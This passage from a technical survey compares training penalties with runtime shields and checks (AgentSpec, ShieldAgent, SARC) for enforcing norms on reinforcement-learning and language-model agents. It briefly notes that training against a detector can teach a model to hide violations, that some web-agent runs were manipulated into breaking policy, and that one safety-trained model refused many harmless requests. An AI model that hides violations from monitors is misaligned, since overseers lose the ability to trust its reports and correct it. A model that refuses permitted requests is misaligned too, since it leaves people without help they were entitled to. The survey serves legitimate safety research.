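False alarms affect penalties more than shields. Suppose the detector also reports 1% of green lights as red. A shield stops the car at one green light in 100. With a penalty of 100, the car loses an average of 1 point for each green light it drives through, less than the 2 points it gains, so it keeps driving. With a penalty of 1,000, it loses 10 points on average, so it learns to stop at every green light. A strictly ranked agent would stop at every green light however small the penalty, because any expected violation outweighs the time saved. A designer who raises the penalty to be certain of compliance therefore needs a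 detector with very few false alarms.

A shield can include the detector's errors in its model, but it may then stop the car at lights that aren't red. A classical shield would have to treat every light as possibly red and stop the car at all of them. A probabilistic shield could use the probability that a light is red. If half of all lights are red and the detector has no false alarms, a light reported as "not red" is red 4.8% of the time. A shield that allows a 5% risk would let the car drive on at such a light, while one that allows only 1% would stop it at every light.

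It also matters whether the 5% miss rate applies to each light or to each camera frame. If misses were independent across frames, the detector would miss the light in four consecutive frames only about six times in a million. But a truck that hides the light in one frame usually hides it in the next. The Pac-Man and merchant experiments took their labels from the game itself, so they provide no evidence about such errors.

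### The guarantees compared

All the guarantees below assume correct labels and correctly written norms.

| Approach | What the proof establishes | Covers training? | Further assumptions | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fixed penalty | the best policy never breaks the norm | no | a compliant policy exists, the penalty exceeds the threshold, training finds the best policy | the agent finds a violation that pays, or training falls short |
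| strict ranking | the best policy has the fewest expected discounted violations | no | training finds the best policy | the agent avoids all risk by doing nothing |
| limit on violations | the average cost stays within the limit | no | training solves the constrained problem | violations cluster in a few runs or come late |
| normative supervisor | each action complies if any available action does | yes | none about the future | the agent walks into a state where every action breaks a norm |
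| classical shield | no run breaks the rule | yes | the model includes every possible event, and the agent starts where a safe strategy exists | an event outside the model, or no shield exists |
| shield with a risk allowance | the probability of a violation stays within the limit | yes | the model's probabilities are right | the true risk exceeds the limit unnoticed |
| robust shield | the same, with a stated confidence | yes, once sampling is complete | the intervals contain the true probabilities | too few samples, so low reward or no shield |
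| adaptive shield | no bound on violations with random exploration | no | the designer knows which transitions are possible | violations while the agent explores |

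## Whether the comparison carries over to language-model agents

Formally, a language model fits the same framework as Pac-Man or the merchant. The state is the text so far, an action is the next token (a word or part of one), and the policy is the model itself, which gives a probability to every possible next token. If the model has tools, it can also write commands, for example to send an email or run code. Another program executes each command and adds the result to the text. Developers train these models mainly on existing writing and then partly by reinforcement learning. They can impose a norm as a penalty during reinforcement learning or as a check on the model's commands.

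### Another model as the judge

The game's code records when Pac-Man eats a ghost, but there is no comparable record of when a reply is insulting, so developers use other models to judge replies. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, and a reward model learns to predict which they prefer. Developers then train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly.

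Rule-based rewards add explicit norms to this score. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, break OpenAI's rules for answering unsafe requests into yes-or-no statements, such as "the response contains a short apology" or "the response criticizes the user". A grader, which is also a language model, estimates the probability $\phi_i(p,c)$ that statement $i$ is true of response $c$ to prompt $p$. The total reward is

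$$R_{\text{tot}}(p,c) = R_{\text{rm}}(p,c) + \sum_i w_i\,\phi_i(p,c)$$

where $R_{\text{rm}}$ is the reward model's score for helpfulness and the weights $w_i$ act as penalties and bonuses.

To set the weights, the researchers generate several responses to each prompt whose correct ranking they know, for example a good refusal, two refusals with faults, and a response with the forbidden content. They then fit the weights so that the total reward reproduces that ranking. Normative restraining bolts also derive penalties from a ranking, but that ranking covers all the policies that could be best, while this one covers only a sample of responses.

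Suppose the reward model gives 3 points to a response with forbidden instructions and 1 point to a short refusal, and a weight of −4 is multiplied by the grader's probability that the content is forbidden. If that probability is 90%, the first response scores $3 - 3.6 = -0.6$, which is below the refusal's score. If it is only 40%, the response scores $3 - 1.6 = 1.4$, which is above it. The penalty is large enough to make the refusal score higher only when the probability is above 50%.

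The grader therefore matters as much as the weights. Mu and colleagues tried four sizes of grader, and average accuracy rose from 44% for the smallest, which is worse than chance, to 94% for the largest. Their method scored 97.1 on a combined measure of safety and usefulness, against 91.7 for training on human safety judgements and 95.8 for training on helpfulness alone. The model trained on human judgements was about as safe, but it refused many more harmless requests, much as a car can avoid accidents by staying in its garage.

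### From an average to a worst case

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) applied a constrained Markov decision process to language models. Crowdworkers judged helpfulness and harmlessness separately, and the researchers trained a reward model on the helpfulness judgments and a cost model on the harmlessness judgments. The cost is positive for harmful responses and negative for harmless ones. A Lagrangian multiplier, which rises and falls with the measured cost, determines how heavily training penalizes harm. After three rounds of this training, human judges found a small model more helpful and less harmful.

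The researchers first required every response to have a cost of at most zero. Because this is hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, they limited the average cost instead. The change matters more here than in the merchant's game, where a violation has a cost of 1 and compliance has a cost of 0. In Safe RLHF, very harmless responses have negative costs, which can offset the cost of a harmful one. For example, nine responses with a cost of −2 and one with a cost of 10 average −0.8, which meets a limit of −0.5.

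Later methods change the constraint or how it is enforced. According to *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026), HC-RLHF replaces the average with a high-confidence guarantee, RAD constrains the whole distribution of costs, and SafeDPO replaces reinforcement learning with supervised learning. The paper's own method leaves the model unchanged and weighs reward against cost while the model writes its answer. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extends the Lagrangian approach to models that handle more than text, and *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) returns to a fixed penalty.

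The method that Zimmer and colleagues use to make small models reason like a larger "teacher" model comes closest to a ban. A token's cost $C_t$ is high if the teacher considers it unlikely, and the average cost must stay within a limit $d$ at every point in the answer:

$$\max_{T \ge 1}\ \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} C_t \le d$$

Suppose the cost limit is 1 per step and there are two answers of two steps each. The steps cost 1 and 1 in the first answer, and 2 and 0 in the second. Both answers average 1 per step, so a penalty on total cost lowers their scores equally, and the one with the higher task reward scores higher. The worst-case constraint rules out the second answer at its first step, where the cost exceeds the limit.

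An answer that breaks the constraint earns $-n$ instead of the task reward. Raising $n$ can only lower a policy's score or leave it unchanged, so the best achievable score falls or stays the same. It can't fall below the score of a policy that always complies, because that score doesn't depend on $n$. In the limit as $n$ grows to infinity, any policy with a positive probability of a violation scores minus infinity. An optimal policy with a finite score therefore breaks the constraint with probability zero.

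A finite penalty already limits how often a policy can break the constraint and still score as well as a compliant one. Suppose the highest task reward is 1, some compliant policy earns 0.7, and the penalty is $n$. A policy that breaks the constraint with probability $q$ scores at most $(1-q) - qn$, so it can match the compliant policy only if $q \le 0.3/(n+1)$. That limit is 1.4% for $n = 20$, the value Zimmer and colleagues used, and 0.03% for $n = 1{,}000$.

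The theorem assumes a finite score, so it gives no guidance on normative deadlocks, where every possible answer to some prompt breaks the constraint and every policy therefore scores minus infinity in the limit.

The theorem also covers only the best policy. In training, the small models met the constraint almost 100% of the time. When Zimmer and colleagues tested models on new problems with the same limit as in training, 87%, 63% and 60% of answers complied in the three settings, compared with 29%, 14% and 1% for models trained on the task reward alone. They suggest that the shortfall comes from the change of problems, which is probably right, so a larger penalty might not remove it. Their constraint concerns resemblance to a teacher, and a norm of conduct might carry over to new situations at a different rate.

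### Checks on the agent's commands

Runtime enforcement leaves the model unchanged and inspects each command before another program executes it. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) provides a small language for writing enforcement rules, each with a trigger, a condition and a response. For example, a rule can require the user to confirm before an agent transfers money to someone who is not a family member. Other responses are to stop the agent, run a fixed action, or tell the model which rule it would break so that it can plan something else.

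One study tested hand-written rules on three kinds of agent. A coding agent received 750 risky instructions in 25 categories and tried to run 422 programs. The rules flagged 333 of these, or 79%. The share rises to 91% without two categories whose programs turned out not to contain the risk. Human inspectors then judged 58 of the flagged programs harmless and let them run.

With the rules, a household robot carried out none of the dangerous instructions. Before that, it had carried out up to 79% of them in some categories. Its success on safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. A self-driving system with rules obeyed the law in all eight test scenarios. Checking a condition took 1 to 3 milliseconds, while the coding and household agents took 10 to 25 seconds per task. However, Wang and colleagues wrote the rules from descriptions of the same kinds of danger they tested, so these results are a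 poor guide to unlisted dangers.

Rules that OpenAI's o1 model wrote were less reliable. For the household robot, 96% of the actions they flagged were risky, but they flagged only 71% of all risky actions. One rule banned all pouring, which would stop the robot from watering a plant. Another did not flag heating a kettle full of wine as unsafe.

*ShieldAgent* (Chen, Kang and Li, 2025) uses a language model to extract rules from policy documents and translate them into temporal logic. A second agent uses software tools to establish the facts and check each rule. Because some extracted rules are wrong, the program also learns a weight for each one. It compares the total weight of the rules satisfied by taking an action with the total for not taking it, and turns the comparison into probabilities.

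Suppose sending a message breaks one rule with a weight of 2 and not sending it breaks none. The probabilities are 0.12 for sending and 0.88 for not sending, so the program blocks the message. With a weight of 0.1, the probabilities are 0.475 and 0.525, and a program that allows a difference of up to 0.1 lets the message through. A low weight limits the harm from a badly extracted rule, but it also means the rule can be outweighed, like a small penalty.

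On recorded runs of a web agent, some of them manipulated so that the agent broke a rule, ShieldAgent judged 90% to 92% correctly. It wrongly flagged 4.8% of safe runs and took more than 30 seconds per run. The researchers also let it give feedback to a working agent at each step. The next table gives the percentage of successfully completed tasks in which the agent followed the policy:

| Website | Agent alone | Agent with GPT-4o as judge | Agent with ShieldAgent |
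|---|---|---|---|
| online shop | 46.8 | 50.2 | 65.3 |
| content management | 53.2 | 56.1 | 68.4 |
| Reddit | 45.9 | 48.3 | 60.2 |
| GitLab | 22.8 | 26.5 | 50.7 |
| maps | 67.9 | 70.2 | 80.5 |
| customer records | 36.0 | 38.5 | 55.9 |

ShieldAgent did best on every site, but on GitLab the agent still broke the policy in about half of its successful tasks. The agent could respond to the feedback in any way, so feedback is a weaker intervention than deleting an action from Pac-Man's list of available actions.

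### Where SARC places its checks

Besanson, who argued from rare violations that finite penalties can't in general replace hard rules, puts the rules in the software around the agent. SARC has four enforcement points:

- A gate before each action blocks whatever breaks a hard rule.
- A monitor during the action can interrupt it, for example when its cost passes a budget.
- An auditor after the action compares the new state with the old one and can prevent the next action.
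- A router sends doubtful cases to a person, and the system refuses the action if nobody answers in time.

The rules can be in the prompt, in the program that runs the agent, in the tool, or outside the agent's software, for example in a company's network controls. Besanson considers the prompt too weak for hard rules because the model can reinterpret it, and external controls the strongest. A check should also take no longer than the tool call and should not need another language model, which would bring back the unpredictability that the check is meant to limit. Most AgentSpec rules meet both conditions, but ShieldAgent does not.

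In a simulated purchasing task, SARC allowed no violations of hard rules when its checks were exact. When Besanson added errors to the checks, violations increased with the errors. The comparison included other runtime controls but no agent trained with a penalty.

### "Do not email outside the company"

Suppose a company trains an office assistant in a simulator, where it earns 1 point for finishing a task. In some tasks, emailing an outside contractor raises the chance of success from 60% to 100%, a gain of 0.4 points. If a grader reads each run and detects 80% of outside emails, the penalty must exceed $0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5$ points for emailing to lower the assistant's expected reward, so a penalty of 5 is well above the minimum.

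With this penalty, the assistant should learn to plan without the contractor, perhaps by asking a colleague instead. But the margin does not help with violations that the grader never detects. If an internal mailing list has outside members and the grader sees only an internal address, the expected penalty for writing to the list is zero. The training also does not guarantee how the assistant will behave in a real office.

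As a runtime rule, the norm is triggered by the "send email" command and stops it if any recipient's address is outside the company. A program can check this exactly by comparing addresses, provided it looks up the members of each mailing list. The rule works from the first message, however badly the assistant has learned. If the company decides to allow one contractor, someone adds an exception, whereas the penalty-trained assistant would need retraining.

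The rule covers only the command it is attached to. A calendar invitation can also send mail, so the company would do better to enforce the norm on its mail server, which handles mail from both. In SARC, this is the strongest place for a hard rule.

The check has the same weakness as online compliance checking in Pac-Man. An assistant trained with outside email available will keep drafting messages to the contractor, and it wastes effort each time the check blocks one. Training with the penalty and keeping the check should therefore work better than either alone, as it did in Neufeld's small maze, but none of these studies tests the combination on a language-model agent.

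### What the grid worlds provided

A shield needs a model of what can happen next. For the office assistant, that model would have to include every reply a recipient might send and every effect of a program the assistant might run. Nobody has such a model, so AgentSpec and ShieldAgent evaluate the current action based on what has happened so far, much as the normative supervisor evaluates the current state. They don't compute which actions lead to a later violation.

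This matters more once an assistant has obligations as well as prohibitions, because it can usually comply with prohibitions alone by doing nothing. If the company must also answer every customer within a day, the ban on outside email conflicts with that duty whenever a customer writes. The check blocks the reply, and the deadline passes. A designer has to notice the conflict and either write an exception or pass the case to a person.

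A language-model agent's set of actions is also open-ended. Neufeld's filter could list every combination of facts and actions in the merchant's game, but a command may contain any text or program. A designer must therefore describe kinds of action, and o1's rules for the coding agent sometimes covered only the sensitive files named in its examples. Allowing only approved actions avoids such gaps, but it also blocks useful actions that nobody thought to approve.

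Many norms for language-model agents need a fallible classifier, whereas the games came with labels. A program can compare email addresses exactly, but applying "do not send confidential information" requires judging the content. If 10 of 1,000 runs break a norm and the classifier wrongly flags 4.8% of the others, it raises about 48 false alarms and at most 10 correct ones.

Training against a detector can teach a model to hide violations instead of avoiding them. Blocking actions does not fully solve the problem either, since technical boundaries around AI agents failed in 2026.

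### A comparison on one agent

Mu and colleagues compared their rewards with other ways of training, while Chen, Kang and Li compared their guard with other guards. To compare the two approaches, researchers could give one language-model agent a simulated office with email, a calendar and files, and 20 written rules. Some tasks should be easier if the agent breaks a rule, and a few should put two rules in conflict. Copies of the agent would then train and work under different conditions:

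| Condition | Norms in training | Check on commands |
|---|---|---|
| no norms | none | none |
| fixed penalty | penalties of several sizes | none |
| limit on violations | Lagrangian multiplier | none |
| check only | none | after training |
| check throughout | none | during and after training |
| both | fixed penalty | during and after training |

Researchers should give every condition the same computing budget, including any search for penalty values. They should count violations from the simulator's records, because a count by the classifier used for the penalty or the check would leave out the violations that classifier misses. They should report violations during and after training, tasks completed, and harmless actions blocked. They would need about 3,000 test runs without a violation to be 95% confident that the true violation rate is below one in 1,000 runs.

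They should then change a rule, add a tool the agent has never used, and repeat the test without retraining. If the penalty-trained agent kept to the old rules with the new tool while the checks did not cover that tool, the case for putting norms into training would be much stronger. If the agent's violations rose sharply, as the gap between training and test in Zimmer and colleagues' results suggests they might, designers would have good reason to rely on checks and extend them whenever they add a tool.
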